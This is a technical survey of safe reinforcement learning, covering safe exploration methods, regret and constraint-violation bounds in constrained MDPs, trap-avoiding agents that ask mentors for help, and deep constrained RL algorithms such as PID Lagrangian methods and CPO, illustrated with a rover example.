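Similarity can be enough to rule out a danger. Suppose Δ is 0.1 and the walker knows that a step never causes a fall on the practice rope. The chance that the same step causes a fall on the real rope is then at most 0.1. If the walker also knows that every possible outcome has a probability of at least 0.2, a fall must be impossible. ASE's guarantee likewise relies on a smallest nonzero transition probability.

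In ASE, the agent first works out an optimistic route to its goal. It follows this route only if it can show that the route is safe. Otherwise, it takes the safe actions from which it would learn the most about the route. Unlike R-MAX, which explores everything, ASE explores only to gather information relevant to the agent's goal.

Roderick and colleagues prove that, with high probability, ASE meets their requirement of safety over the whole run. The number of steps on which it does noticeably worse than the best safe policy is polynomial in the size of the problem. Besides the similarities, the agent must know the rewards, which are negative for immediately dangerous actions, and an initial set of safe states among which it can move freely. The proof also requires travel between safe states to be reasonably quick, because the agent may have to go back and forth between the place where it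 practices and the place where it needs what it learned.

### Checking a policy against many possible worlds

A robot's position and speed vary continuously, so listing its states is not practical. *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Vignola, Lee and colleagues, 2026) learns a function that predicts the robot's next state from its current state and action. The method, SBSRL, runs in episodes of T steps and requires the expected total cost of every episode to stay under a cap d, even during training.

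Many functions are consistent with the data at any time. Ideally, a policy would meet the cap under all of them, but finding the worst one is generally intractable. SBSRL instead draws M functions from a Gaussian process and requires the policy to meet the cap under every one:

1. Draw M functions before training begins.
2. After each episode, adjust any prediction that the new data make implausible.
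3. Choose the policy with the highest predicted reward whose cost is at most d − Δ_ζ under all M functions. The policy must also pass through enough uncertain territory to be informative.
4. Stop when no policy that meets the safety requirement is informative enough, then drop the requirement to explore and return the best policy.

The method is safe if at least one of the M functions is within a small distance ζ of the true function everywhere. A policy that meets the cap under all M functions also meets it under that one, and the margin Δ_ζ covers the remaining error. Scenario optimisation, an older sampling approach, makes violations unlikely under the distribution that produced the samples. Vignola and colleagues' guarantee applies to one fixed true function and holds from the first episode, whereas conformal methods typically give guarantees after the fact.

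The number of samples needed rises steeply with the number of state variables. If each draw has a 10% chance of being close enough in one variable, 29 draws give 95% confidence that at least one is. With four variables, the chance that a draw is close enough in all of them falls to 0.1⁴, and the same confidence requires about 30,000 draws.

The margin is also hard to keep small. It equals ζ√n T²C/σ, where n is the number of state variables, C is the highest cost per step and σ is the standard deviation of the random noise in each variable. With n = 4, T = 100, C = 1 and σ = 0.1, a margin of one unit of cost requires a function accurate to ζ = 0.000005. Greater accuracy requires more samples.

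Vignola and colleagues prove that, with high probability, every episode's policy meets the cap, and that the algorithm stops after finitely many episodes with a nearly optimal policy. The designer must supply an initial model with a correct bound on its error, and at least one policy must meet the cap by a margin under every function within that bound. This policy serves the same purpose as SafeMDP's initial safe set. The cap applies to the average cost, so a single episode may exceed it, and the agent needs a reset after every episode.

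In the experiments, M was only 30. On two simulated tasks, swinging up a pendulum and swinging up a pole on a cart, SBSRL stayed within the cap throughout training in five runs of each. A version that applied the cap only to the average prediction exceeded it on both tasks. Moldovan and Abbeel's rover had a similar problem when its planner used average terrain without a correction. The main experiments also used a faster sampling scheme that the theorem doesn't cover. In a comparison, this scheme and the one in the theorem produced similar rewards and no violations.

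Vignola and colleagues then used five neural networks in place of the Gaussian process to drive a remote-controlled race car around a stack of tyres. They first trained the networks on 25,000 recorded transitions from a safe but mediocre policy. Over 75 further episodes, repeated three times, the car improved on that policy and kept its average collision cost under the cap, which allowed light contact with the tyres. No theorem covers this version, and its safety depended heavily on the recorded data.

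### Handing control to a backup policy

Another approach is to let the agent propose any action and block the ones it might not recover from. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models* (Goodall and Belardinelli, 2026) assumes that the designer already has a backup policy and an invariant set, a region that the system never leaves while the backup policy is in control. For a pole balanced on a cart, the invariant set could be a small range of positions and speeds around upright.

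Before each action, the shield makes a prediction:

1. Suppose the agent takes its proposed action once and the backup policy then takes over for N steps.
2. Use a Gaussian process to calculate an ellipsoid for each step that should contain the system's state with high probability.
3. Allow the action if every ellipsoid lies within the safe region and the last lies within the invariant set. Otherwise, use the backup policy's action.

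The agent can therefore leave the invariant set as long as it can probably get back. A larger N gives it more room but takes more computation. Goodall and Belardinelli calculate the ellipsoids with formulas because simulation would be slow. For example, showing with 99% confidence that a risk is below one in 10,000 takes about 46,000 simulated runs without a failure.

If the system starts in the invariant set and the shield allows a risk of ε_t at step t, the total risk is at most the sum of these allowances. With an allowance of one in 10,000 per step, the total risk over 1,000 steps is at most 10%. In an endless run, the allowances have to shrink toward zero for their sum to stay finite. For example, allowances that add up to 10% could start at 6% and fall to six in 100 million by the thousandth step.

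This bound depends on the accuracy of the ellipsoids. The theorem assumes that the Gaussian process is well calibrated and that the predicted states are close to normally distributed. Goodall and Belardinelli tested the second assumption with 5,000 samples per step. In one obstacle-avoidance task, the predictions failed the test at 13 of 21 steps, including the last nine. With so many samples, the test can detect harmless departures from normality, but the shield relies on the far tail of the distribution, where small departures matter most.

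Another weakness is the size of the ellipsoids, which Goodall and Belardinelli set from the normal distribution of a single variable. With four variables, an ellipsoid meant to contain 99.99% of the probability contains only about 99.2%. The margin is correct for one flat boundary, so the true risk depends on how many boundaries the system could cross.

The table shows average returns at the end of training, with the estimated probability of staying safe in brackets. DMPS is a shield that uses the exact dynamics, and CPO is a learning method that caps expected cost.

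| Task | Recovery-based shield | DMPS | CPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drive a weak car up a hill | 91.3 (100%) | 81.2 (100%) | −30.4 (99.5%) |
| Balance a pole while moving at a set speed | 30.7 (100%) | 65.1 (100%) | 152.0 (98.0%) |
| Avoid an awkwardly placed obstacle | 22.9 (100%) | 20.2 (100%) | 15.3 (93.9%) |
| Make a one-legged robot hop | 1,000 (100%) | 1,000 (100%) | 1,005 (97.6%) |

By the end of training, the shield prevented violations on all ten tasks, but some occurred early on, before the Gaussian process was well calibrated. Its caution can also hurt performance, as the pole task shows. The score of 1,000 on the hopping task is the reward for staying upright for 1,000 steps. It reflects the backup policy rather than anything the agent learned, because the shield overrode the agent at every step.

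The backup policy for the hopping task also required prior knowledge. Goodall and Belardinelli derived it from the simulator's equations, which would not be available for an unknown system. Their follow-up, *RECREG* (2026), removes this requirement for problems with a finite number of states by learning the backup policy as well. If the agent also has to learn the transition probabilities, the guarantee applies only after it has tried every action in every state many times. Some of those actions drive it into the crater, so it needs restarts until the guarantee applies.

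### When unsafe ground separates safe regions

None of these methods can lead an agent across ground that is truly unsafe. If a safe plateau lies on the far side of a ravine, a rover using SafeMDP or SNO-MDP will never reach it. This doesn't violate the methods' guarantees, which cover only what the agent can safely reach. An owner who knew of a safe spot on the plateau couldn't add it to the initial set, because the proof requires safe travel between all the initial states. The owner would have to take the rover there and start a separate exploration.

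Safe squares can also block the agent's path if it cannot prove that they are safe. Suppose again that the threshold is 0 and L is 2 per square, and a long corridor has a safety value of 1 throughout. From a measurement inside the corridor, the agent can infer only that the next square's value is at least −1. It can enter as far as measurements from outside allow, but it cannot reach the other end.

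ASE can overcome this kind of barrier if the agent has somewhere similar to practise. It still excludes what Roderick and colleagues call safe islands, places where the agent would be safe but from which it has no safe way back. Even if the crater floor held the best rewards on the map, ASE would keep the rover out, and its guarantee would compare the rover only with policies that also stay out. The way back must also be safe with probability 1, so a bridge with a 0.1% chance of collapse doesn't count.

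In SBSRL, the gap is between policies instead of places. Suppose a car can pass an obstacle on either side, but the designer's initial model shows only the left side to be safe. Gradually changing the left-hand route into the right-hand one produces some policies that hit the obstacle. Vignola and colleagues guarantee a nearly optimal result only among policies connected to the initial ones by a continuous series of safe policies, which here means the left-hand routes. The car restarts after each episode, so it could try the right side without crossing the obstacle. The algorithm may choose a right-hand route if all M functions predict an acceptable cost, but the theorem does not guarantee that it will.

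Recovery-based shielding also requires that the backup policy be able to return the system to the invariant set within N steps, so a distant region may be off limits even if the whole route to it is safe. Extending N helps only if the backup policy can complete the longer return and the predictions remain precise enough for the ellipsoids to fit within the safe region.

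## What can be guaranteed while learning, with restarts and without

SafeMDP, SBSRL and recovery-based shielding all start with some prior knowledge about safety, such as a few safe states, a rough model or a backup policy. A learner without such knowledge will sometimes exceed its cap before it learns which policies meet it. A proof can then only bound the total amount by which the learner exceeds the cap and the reward it loses while learning. These bounds depend above all on whether somebody restarts the agent after a mistake.

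### Learning with a restart after every episode

Efroni, Mannor and Pirotta (2020), in *Exploration-Exploitation in Constrained MDPs*, studied an agent that must learn the transition probabilities, rewards and costs of a CMDP. It runs K episodes of H steps from the same starting state and chooses a policy before each episode. Its regret is the reward it loses compared with the best policy that meets the cap on expected cost. Its violation is the amount by which the expected cost of its policies exceeds the cap, summed over all episodes.

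Their main algorithm, OptCMDP, is optimistic about costs as well as rewards:

1. Estimate the transition probabilities, rewards and costs from the data so far, with a margin of error for each.
2. Consider every CMDP that lies within these margins.
3. Use an enlarged version of Altman's linear program to find the best policy that meets the cap in at least one of them.
4. Run that policy for one episode and repeat.

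The true CMDP very probably lies within the margins, so if any policy meets the true cap, the program has a solution. A faster version subtracts the uncertainty from the estimated costs and solves a single CMDP. In both versions, the agent treats an untried action as low-cost until the data show otherwise, so it can easily exceed the cap early in learning.

Efroni and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the regret and the violation both grow no faster than about √K, so the average violation per episode tends to zero. The bounds also contain a factor of H² and another that grows with the number of states.

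### When safe episodes offset unsafe ones

Solving a large linear program after every episode is slow, so most practical algorithms instead adjust a Lagrange multiplier and solve or improve an ordinary MDP. Efroni and colleagues analysed two algorithms of this kind and again obtained bounds of about √K. But these bounds use a weaker measure of violation, in which a policy below the cap counts as a negative violation and offsets positive ones in other episodes.

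The rover with two routes shows the difference between the two counts. The safe route earns 1 point with no risk, the fast route earns 10 with a risk of 0.05, and the cap is 0.01. Suppose the rover takes the fast route in every fifth episode. That episode exceeds the cap by 0.04, and the four safe ones stay below it by 0.01 each, so the differences sum to zero. The average reward is 2.8, the same as the best policy's. Under the weaker count, which lets safe episodes offset risky ones, this rover has no regret and no violation. If only the excesses are added up, its violation over 10,000 episodes is 2,000 × 0.04 = 80.

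Müller, Alatur and colleagues (2024), in *Truly No-Regret Learning in Constrained MDPs*, object that an algorithm can score zero by the weaker count while being unsafe in every other episode, because that count lets overcautious episodes offset unsafe ones. In driving, for example, extra caution in one episode doesn't undo a crash in another.

How much this matters depends on what the cap is for. If the cost is 1 for a catastrophe, the expected number of catastrophes is K times the cap plus the violation by the weaker count, so a bound on the weaker count is enough to limit the total. The rover that takes the fast route every fifth time has 100 expected catastrophes in 10,000 episodes, the same as the optimal policy, which chooses the fast route at random with probability 0.2. But under the fixed schedule, a passenger on every fifth trip faces a risk of 5%, and the operator knows in advance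 which trips those are. An owner who wants each trip to meet the cap needs a bound on the stronger count.

### Making the policies settle down

Overly risky and overly cautious policies offset each other because of how the algorithms work, not because the proof is loose. Adjusting a multiplier tends to make the agent swing between the two, so only the average of the policies is sure to converge.

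*Cancellation-Free Regret Bounds for Lagrangian Approaches in Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (Müller, Ramponi and colleagues, 2023) damps these swings with an extra penalty that grows with the square of the violation. Its algorithm achieves bounds of about √K by the stronger count, so at most about √K/ε episodes can exceed the cap by ε or more. For ε = 0.1, that is 1,000 episodes in 10,000, or 10,000 in a million, ignoring constants. The algorithm needs a known policy that stays strictly below the cap, and the agent follows that policy during a pre-training phase.

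The 2024 algorithm by Müller and colleagues requires only that such a policy exist (the Slater condition). It adds two terms to the Lagrangian, each weighted by a small τ. The first rewards randomness in the policy. Without this term, the rover switches completely from one route to the other when the multiplier passes 180. The term makes the share of fast trips change smoothly, so the rover can settle on one fast trip in five.

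The second term holds the multiplier down, which introduces a small error because the multiplier stops changing when the violation equals τ times the multiplier. With a multiplier of 180, keeping the violation below 0.001 requires τ to be below about 0.000006. But a smaller τ slows convergence, so τ has to balance accuracy against speed. Müller and colleagues prove that, with a suitable τ, the violation by the stronger count grows more slowly than K. In their tests on simple environments, the unregularised algorithms did not achieve this.

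### Staying under the cap from the first episode

A learner that knows a strictly safe policy can avoid violations altogether. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) describes two such algorithms, by Liu and colleagues (2021) and Stradi and colleagues (2024). Both also assume that the agent observes its safety costs and restarts periodically.

A simple calculation shows why the known policy helps. Suppose the cap on risk is q and the known policy has a risk of q − m, where m is its safety margin. Before each episode, the agent chooses an unfamiliar policy with probability θ and the known one otherwise. If the data so far show that the unfamiliar policy's risk is at most u, the mixture meets the cap as long as

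θ ≤ m / (u − q + m).

For the rover, the known policy is the safe route, so m = 0.01. At first, the fast route might always end in catastrophe, so u = 1 and the rover can take it in only one episode in 100. Once the data have reduced u to 0.1, the rover can take it in one episode in 10. As u approaches the true risk of 0.05, θ approaches 0.2, the best share under the cap.

The margin therefore determines how fast the agent can learn. With a margin of 0.001 instead of 0.01, the rover could try the fast route only about once in 1,000 episodes at first, and with no margin it could never try it. In the 2023 algorithm by Müller and colleagues, the length of the pre-training phase rises with 1/m² when the margin m is small. For a cap on the probability of catastrophe, the margin cannot exceed the cap, so a strict cap makes learning slow. With 100 squares, three actions, two possible outcomes per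 move, 100 steps per episode and a margin of 0.01, their formula gives more than 10¹⁴ episodes, even with its constants left out.

In some papers, "zero violation" applies only to the final policy. *Achieving Zero Constraint Violation for Constrained Reinforcement Learning via Primal-Dual Approach* (Bai, Bedi and colleagues, 2021) tightens the cap slightly during training so that the final policy stays within the original cap despite estimation errors. Its algorithm needs a number of samples proportional to 1/ε² to come within ε of the best reward, compared with 1/ε⁵ for the best earlier method. But it assumes a generative model, which lets the learner sample any action in any state as often as the algorithm requires, including driving a rover off the crater's edge.

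### A hundred catastrophes in 10,000 episodes

A learner with zero constraint violation can still have catastrophes, because the constraint only caps their probability. With a cap of 1% per episode, 10,000 episodes can include up to 100 catastrophes on average.

Lowering the cap to zero does not remove the problem if the violation may still grow like √K. With a cap of zero and a cost of 1 for each catastrophe, the violation is the expected number of catastrophes, so that number may also grow like √K.

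| Episodes | Catastrophes allowed by a violation of √K | Average risk per episode |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 100 | 1% |
| 1,000,000 | 1,000 | 0.1% |
| 100,000,000 | 10,000 | 0.01% |

The average risk falls, so the agent is learning by the usual standard, but the number of catastrophes keeps rising.

The constants in Efroni and colleagues' bound weaken it further. With 100 steps per episode, its factor of H² is 10,000. Even if every other constant factor were 1, the bound would exceed the number of episodes until there had been 100 million, so up to that point it would allow a catastrophe in every episode. This is a worst-case bound and a real learner may do far better, but the proof does not show that it will.

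### Two actions and no second chance

Without restarts, even slow growth in constraint violation cannot be guaranteed in general. For example, Yu, Bae and Lee's √T bounds for tasks that never end hold only if there is no trap that the agent could have avoided.

*Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2019) gives the basic argument for why some such assumption is necessary. An agent has two actions, a and b. In one world, a earns 1 point and leaves the agent where it is, while b sends it to a state where it earns nothing forever. In the other world, the effects are swapped. The agent can't tell the worlds apart before it acts.

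Suppose the agent's first action is a with probability p. In the first world it enters the trap with probability at least 1 − p, and in the second with probability at least p. Either p or 1 − p is at least one half, so in one of the worlds the expected regret over T steps is at least about T/2. Learning faster afterwards doesn't help, because the only informative observation comes from the action that may trap the agent.

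Suppose the agent also has a third action, waiting, which earns 0.6 points per step and never leads to the trap. If the two worlds are equally likely, waiting forever is better than gambling on a or b, which earns 0.5 points per step on average. But the waiting agent still earns 0.4 points per step less than an agent that knew which of a and b was safe. An agent that tries both a and b is certain to be trapped.

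Measuring regret only from the states the agent has reached hides this result. Kosoy notes that algorithms designed for low regret by this measure in sufficiently general classes of environments eventually enter every trap they encounter.

### Why an agent that keeps exploring is destroyed

In *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020) proved a much more general version. Their agent acts in a world that never restarts, where what happens next may depend on everything that has happened so far. It has to allow for every environment whose probabilities a computer could calculate. Rewards lie between 0 and 1, and the value of a policy is a weighted average of future rewards, so its maximum is 1.

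An agent is strongly asymptotically optimal if, in every such environment, the gap between its value and the best value still achievable tends to zero with probability 1. The best value is calculated from the agent's current situation, so a rover trapped on a crater floor can easily meet this condition, even though it would have done better by staying out of the crater.

The theorem also relies on the No Heaven assumption, which is that in the true environment the agent's value does not approach 1, as that would require almost perfect rewards forever. Under these conditions, for any event E, with probability 1 either E happens or E becomes inaccessible.

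"Inaccessible" has an exact meaning here. An event is accessible infinitely often if there are a computable policy, a recognisable kind of situation, a number of steps k and a probability ε above zero such that:

- the situation keeps recurring forever, and
- following the policy for k steps from that situation causes the event with probability at least ε.

An event that does not meet this definition has become inaccessible. If E is the agent's destruction, then by the theorem the agent either is destroyed or eventually loses every recurring opportunity to destroy itself. Cohen and colleagues call the second outcome incapacitation.

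In the proof, an agent tries some risky manoeuvre 50 times and then stops. There is a computable environment that has behaved exactly like the true one so far, but in which a 51st attempt brings perfect rewards forever. An agent that is optimal in every environment must therefore try again, and the same argument applies after every later attempt. If each attempt has a 1% chance of destroying the agent, it survives 100 attempts with probability 0.37 and 1,000 attempts with probability 0.00004.

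A second theorem covers agents that are optimal only on average over time. Its conclusion is weaker because these agents may skip rare opportunities. The event either happens or is no longer accessible from any situation in which the agent spends a positive share of its time.

The word "incapacitated" covers some harmless outcomes. A rover that had moved to a plain with no route to any crater would count, even though its owner would want it there. Cohen and colleagues concede that nobody would call a chess program incapacitated just because it cannot destroy itself, but they argue that an advanced agent in the real world could not lose every means of destroying itself without losing much else.

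A designer can also avoid the theorem's conclusion by giving up asymptotic optimality. Cohen and colleagues describe an agent that can always earn 0.5 with one action. A second action earns 0 until some unknown time and 1 afterwards, or possibly 0 forever. With a discount factor of 0.9, trying the second action first is worth 0.5875, so the agent should explore. If it tries again at step 100 and still gets 0, the probability that the action will never pay is 102/103. Another attempt is then worth at most about 0.455, so the agent should stop. It may miss a permanent reward, but it no longer takes risks to check for one.

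### Asking an advisor who avoids traps

The agent can solve the two-action problem if it can watch somebody who knows which action is safe. Kosoy lets the agent delegate a decision to an advisor, who acts on its behalf. If the advisor never enters traps and chooses a, the agent knows after one request that a is safe.

Kosoy's advisor has to meet two conditions in every state. It never takes an action that lowers the best long-run value still achievable, and it takes a long-run optimal action with probability greater than ε. The second condition is weak, since an advisor that took an optimal action 2% of the time and otherwise wandered harmlessly would satisfy it for ε = 0.01. Copying such an advisor would earn little reward, so the agent has to work out which of the advisor's safe actions are best.

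The agent starts with N hypotheses, each describing both the environment and the advisor, and one of them must be true. It then proceeds as follows:

1. Draw a hypothesis at random according to the current belief, and plan to follow its best policy for a fixed number of steps.
2. Before each action, check whether the advisor might take it under every hypothesis still in play. If so, the action is safe whichever hypothesis is true, and the agent takes it. Otherwise it delegates.
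3. Update the belief and discard any hypothesis whose probability has fallen below a threshold.

Let n = 1/(1 − γ), the agent's effective planning horizon. Kosoy proves that total regret grows as n^(3/4) and the number of requests as n^(1/4). For a horizon of 10,000 steps, these expressions give 1,000 points of regret and ten requests. But the regret bound also contains a factor of N^(3/2), where N is the number of hypotheses. With ten hypotheses, this factor is about 32. Even if every other factor were 1, the horizon would have to be about ten billion steps for the bound to fall to a tenth of the available reward.

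The proof also requires finitely many states and actions, and the designer must set the algorithm's parameters in advance for a particular discount factor.

Cohen and colleagues proposed an agent called Mentee for their more general environments. It hands control to a mentor with a probability that depends on how much it expects to learn. Its initial uncertainty is finite, so it has only a finite amount to learn, and the probability of handing over control tends to zero. In the long run, its value at least matches the mentor's. The proof assumes that the agent considers the true environment and the mentor's policy among its possibilities, and that its planning horizon does not keep growing.

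Mentee was tested on a ten-by-ten grid where a trapped agent lost 30 points per step forever. The mentor knew where the traps were and avoided them, but otherwise moved at random. Over 20 simulations, Mentee earned more on average than its mentor or any of three asymptotically optimal agents, and it deferred to the mentor on about 7% of steps. However, Mentee is not guaranteed to survive, because the mentor controls only its exploration. When Mentee acts on its own beliefs, it may generalise badly and destroy itself.

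### Pessimism about events that have never happened

*Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) addressed this gap with a pessimistic agent. The agent collects its models of the world, starting with the most probable, until their total probability exceeds β, then chooses the policy with the best worst-case value among them. It asks the mentor when a randomly drawn pair of models, one of the world and one of the mentor, predicts that the mentor would do sufficiently better. It also asks when every policy has a worst-case value of 0.

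The safety proof reverses the argument in the curiosity theorem. For any event E that has never happened, there is a model that matches the true world except that all rewards are 0 after E. Until E happens, no observation can favor the true model over this one. If β is high enough, this model stays in the set, so causing E has a worst-case value of 0. The agent then prefers any policy with a positive worst-case value, and asks for help if there is none.

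The probability that the agent never causes E for the first time is at least

1 − (1 − β) / (c_E w),

where w is the agent's initial probability for the true world and c_E is the relative weight of the model in which E ruins everything. Suppose w is 0.001 and c_E is 0.01. To keep the probability of failure below 1%, β must be at least 0.9999999. Letting the mentor act for a long time first can raise w, after which a less extreme β is enough.

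Unlike with any method based on a cost function, the designer does not have to describe the catastrophe or even think of it. The event only has to be simple enough to compute that the agent's class of models includes a warning about it. The true world and the mentor's policy must again be among the candidates, and true rewards must stay above some positive minimum. Under these conditions, the agent's value in the long run at least matches the mentor's, and its probability of asking the mentor tends to zero.

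The same argument applies to harmless novelties, so the agent may need the mentor to be the first to open a door or cross a bridge. Once the mentor has caused an event, the theorem no longer rules out the agent causing it. If the mentor once drives down a slope and survives by luck, the agent could then do the same. Cohen and Hutter describe the agent as intractable except for very simple classes of models. Their results on reward and requests hold only in the limit, with no bound on how long the agent takes to catch up with its mentor.

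### Asking when a situation is unfamiliar

In a 2024 model by Plaut and colleagues, the agent observes a situation described by n numbers at each step, then either acts or asks a mentor. It makes this choice without computing beliefs about whole worlds. Each action has some probability of avoiding catastrophe at that step, and the chance of getting through all T steps is the product of these probabilities. The agent never sees the probabilities and learns only what the mentor does when asked.

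Their standard is stricter than the usual one, which only requires regret to grow more slowly than T. The gap between the mentor's chance of survival and the agent's must tend to zero as T grows, and so must the share of steps with a request.

An assumption called local generalisation lets the agent apply what it learns in one situation to another. Under this assumption, if the agent is in situation x and copies what the mentor did in situation x′, its chance of avoiding catastrophe differs from the mentor's by at most L times the distance between x and x′.

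This assumption alone is not enough. Plaut and colleagues divide the line from 0 to 1 into many short sections and choose separately for each section which of two actions is correct, so a request in one section gives no information about the others. With a million steps, 1,000 requests, 10,000 sections and L = 1, a wrong action causes a catastrophe with a probability of at most one in 20,000. But the agent has to guess in at least 9,000 sections, and if half its guesses are wrong, its chance of surviving all million steps is about one in 77,000, while the mentor is certain to survive. In general, if the share of steps on which an algorithm makes requests tends to zero, so does its worst-case chance of survival.

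The mentor's policy therefore has to belong to a known class that is simple enough to learn. A finite VC dimension is enough if new situations come from a distribution that is not too concentrated. The VC dimension is the largest number of situations on which policies in the class can produce every combination of two actions. It is 1 for rules such as "brake if the distance is below some threshold". A finite Littlestone dimension is a stricter condition that allows an adversary to choose the situations.

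The follow-up by Plaut and colleagues (2025) gives a more general algorithm and proof. The agent runs an ordinary learning algorithm that predicts the mentor's action, and it asks the mentor at random moments to check its predictions. It also asks whenever it has not yet seen the mentor take the predicted action in a close enough state. The random requests limit how many mistakes the agent makes, and the distance rule limits how dangerous each mistake can be.

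For one feature and a million steps, the agent asks at random about 32,000 times and also whenever the nearest relevant example is more than 0.001 away. The bound allows about 32 mistakes, each adding at most 0.001L to the risk, for a total of at most about 0.03L. These figures, like those in the table, leave out constants and logarithms.

| Features describing a situation | Share of steps with a request, in a million steps | Steps until the share falls to 1% |
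|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3% | 10⁸ |
| 2 | 10% | 10¹² |
| 5 | 32% | 10²⁴ |
| 10 | 53% | 10⁴⁴ |

The 2025 paper proves that an agent can also earn high reward in an MDP with irreversible actions and no restarts, a question the 2024 paper had left open. The agent never sees the probabilities of catastrophe, so its behaviour meets the bound for every possible set of them at once. Plaut and colleagues choose sets that represent the chances of moving to particular states. An agent that meets the bound for these must move through the world almost as the mentor would, so it reaches similarly good states. Its average regret per step and its rate of requests both tend to zero, even with infinitely many states, whereas Kosoy's proof needed a finite number.

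The regret here compares the agent with its mentor, not with the best policy. If the mentor loses one rover in 20, the agent may do the same. Kosoy's agent can outperform a mediocre advisor, but only because the advisor sometimes takes the best action and never enters a trap. Plaut and colleagues argue that anyone who cannot find a mentor who is nearly always safe at a high-stakes task should perhaps not attempt it.

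Local generalisation is the harder assumption to check. In an example from Plaut and colleagues, spots of 3 mm and 3.1 mm on an X-ray usually carry similar risks, but if the danger jumps at 3 mm, a description based on size alone breaks the assumption. The agent doesn't need to know L or the right description, but it needs a reliable measure of how unfamiliar a situation is. A rover whose measure used only slope would treat a sandy 3-degree slope as familiar after seeing a firm one, and would not ask for help.

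In all these methods, the mentor chooses an action instead of approving the agent's choice. Cohen and Hutter's reason is that a mentor may never stumble into a complicated and dangerous sequence of actions, yet fail to recognise one when the agent begins it. But the mentor has to be available whenever the agent asks, and the agent has to be able to wait. On Mars, the signal delay would hold the rover up for more than half an hour at every request.

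## Deep reinforcement learning under constraints and its measured results

A walking robot with a dozen joints has too many possible states for Altman's linear program or for any list of hypotheses. Deep reinforcement learning instead uses a neural network as the policy. The network maps sensor readings to action probabilities, and training adjusts its thousands of parameters in small steps. The constrained MDP still sets the cap, but the algorithm can only approach it gradually, usually in a simulator that restarts after every episode.

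### Updating the policy and the multiplier in turn

The most common method is the Lagrangian one. It repeats three steps:

1. Run the current policy for some episodes and measure its average cost, C.
2. Adjust the network slightly in the direction that increases reward minus λ times cost.
3. Replace the multiplier λ with max(0, λ + κ(C − q)), where q is the cap and κ is a step size.

Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, explain why this makes the cost overshoot the cap and then oscillate around it. The multiplier adds up past violations, so it keeps rising while the cost is above the cap. It peaks just as the cost returns to the cap, which pushes the cost well below the cap.

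Suppose the cap is 25 and the cost starts there, with λ = 0 and κ = 0.04. At each update, pursuing reward raises the cost by 5 and each unit of λ lowers it by 1, so λ = 5 would hold the cost steady. But the cost climbs to about 50 before λ reaches 5, and λ is about 10 by the time the cost returns to 25. The cost then falls to almost 0, λ falls too, and the cycle begins again.

An integral controller responds only to accumulated error, and engineers know how to reduce its oscillations. Stooke and colleagues add two terms to the multiplier. One is proportional to the current violation, so the penalty responds immediately and falls as the cost falls. The other responds to any increase in cost since the last update, so it can act before the cost reaches the cap. In the example, adding 0.2 times the current violation to λ lowers the peak cost from 50 to 39, and the cost then drops only to 23.

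Most of the simulated robot tasks tested showed overshoot or slow oscillation. Increasing κ reduced these swings, but at high settings the Lagrange multiplier jumped between extremes and the robot earned less reward. The proportional term removed most of the oscillation over a wide range of κ while keeping the reward high, but it doesn't guarantee that every policy during training meets the cap. Existing convergence proofs for the Lagrangian method also allow many violations, because they require the multiplier to change more slowly than the policy.

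### Small updates and a bound on the violation

In *Constrained Policy Optimization* (2017), Achiam, Held and colleagues tried to keep every policy close to satisfying the constraints during training. Their algorithm, CPO, computes the Lagrange multiplier from scratch at each update.

The difficulty is that the algorithm has to predict the cost of a policy it hasn't yet run. CPO makes the prediction using states that the old policy visited. This is accurate only if the new policy visits similar states, so CPO limits how much the action probabilities can change. It measures the change by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two distributions, averaged over the visited states. If this average is at most ν and the predicted cost is within the cap, the new policy's true discounted cost satisfies

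D(π_new) ≤ q + √(2ν) γε / (1 − γ)².

Here γ is the discount factor. Across all states, ε is the largest change in the old policy's expected future cost if the new policy chose only the next action.

The bound is very loose when γ is close to 1. With γ = 0.99, ν = 0.01 and ε = 1, it allows a violation of about 1,400. If each step costs at most 1, the total discounted cost can't exceed 100, so the bound rules out no policy. Reducing the permitted violation to 1 with the same ε would require ν to be about 5 × 10⁻⁹, and the policy would hardly change at each update.

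The practical algorithm also departs from the theorem by treating reward and cost as linear in the network's parameters, estimating them from a limited number of episodes, and solving the resulting equations approximately. The updated policy can therefore exceed the cap by more than predicted. If no small update can then meet the cap, CPO ignores reward and takes a step to reduce cost. Achiam and colleagues also added a safety margin to the cost, using a learned estimate of the probability of soon entering an unsafe state.

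In the original paper's tests, CPO kept the cost close to the cap while simulated robots ran in circles or collected objects. A Lagrangian method usually met the cap by the end of training but not throughout it. In one task, a four-legged robot trained with the Lagrangian method stayed near the cap until it learned to run, and then its cost rose faster than the multiplier could respond. Fixed penalties did worse. In the same task, a penalty of 1 led to very high costs, and a penalty of 5 led to a robot that earned no reward.

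Ray, Achiam and Amodei found the opposite ranking in a larger comparison, *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. They trained several algorithms three times on each of 18 tasks. CPO earned 78% as much reward as an unconstrained agent but had 59% of that agent's excess cost. Two Lagrangian methods earned only 24% and 33% as much reward as the unconstrained agent but had about 2–3% of its excess cost.

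Results for CPO also depend heavily on the code. *Safety-Gymnasium* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) compared three implementations on a task in which a robot presses buttons while avoiding hazards. Their average costs were 1.6, 3.0 and 3.3 times the limit, and they earned 12%, 70% and 3% of an unconstrained agent's reward. The same theorem applies to all three, so it is of little use in predicting how a particular implementation will behave.

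### Learning a way back

Moldovan and Abbeel calculated a return policy from a model of the terrain, but deep reinforcement learning can learn one from experience. In *Leave No Trace* (2018), Benjamin Eysenbach and coworkers trained two policies together, one for the task and one that returns the robot to its starting conditions. Training the second policy also produces an estimate of how well a return would go after each possible action. If the task policy proposes an action whose estimate is too low, the return policy takes over. If the return fails, somebody has to reset the robot.

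Recovery RL also switches between two policies, but its second policy, the recovery policy, is trained to avoid violations rather than to return to the starting state. Recovery RL first trains a network to estimate the probability of a future violation, using recorded data that include violations. The task policy acts unless this estimate is high, in which case the recovery policy takes over.

These methods don't require the known backup policy or the formulas of recovery-based shielding, but their safety depends on a neural network's estimates, which are least reliable where the agent has little data. A network trained without examples of craters may rate a crater's edge as safe. Training also requires examples of failure. Recovery RL gets them from earlier recordings, and Leave No Trace relies on resets when its return policy fails.

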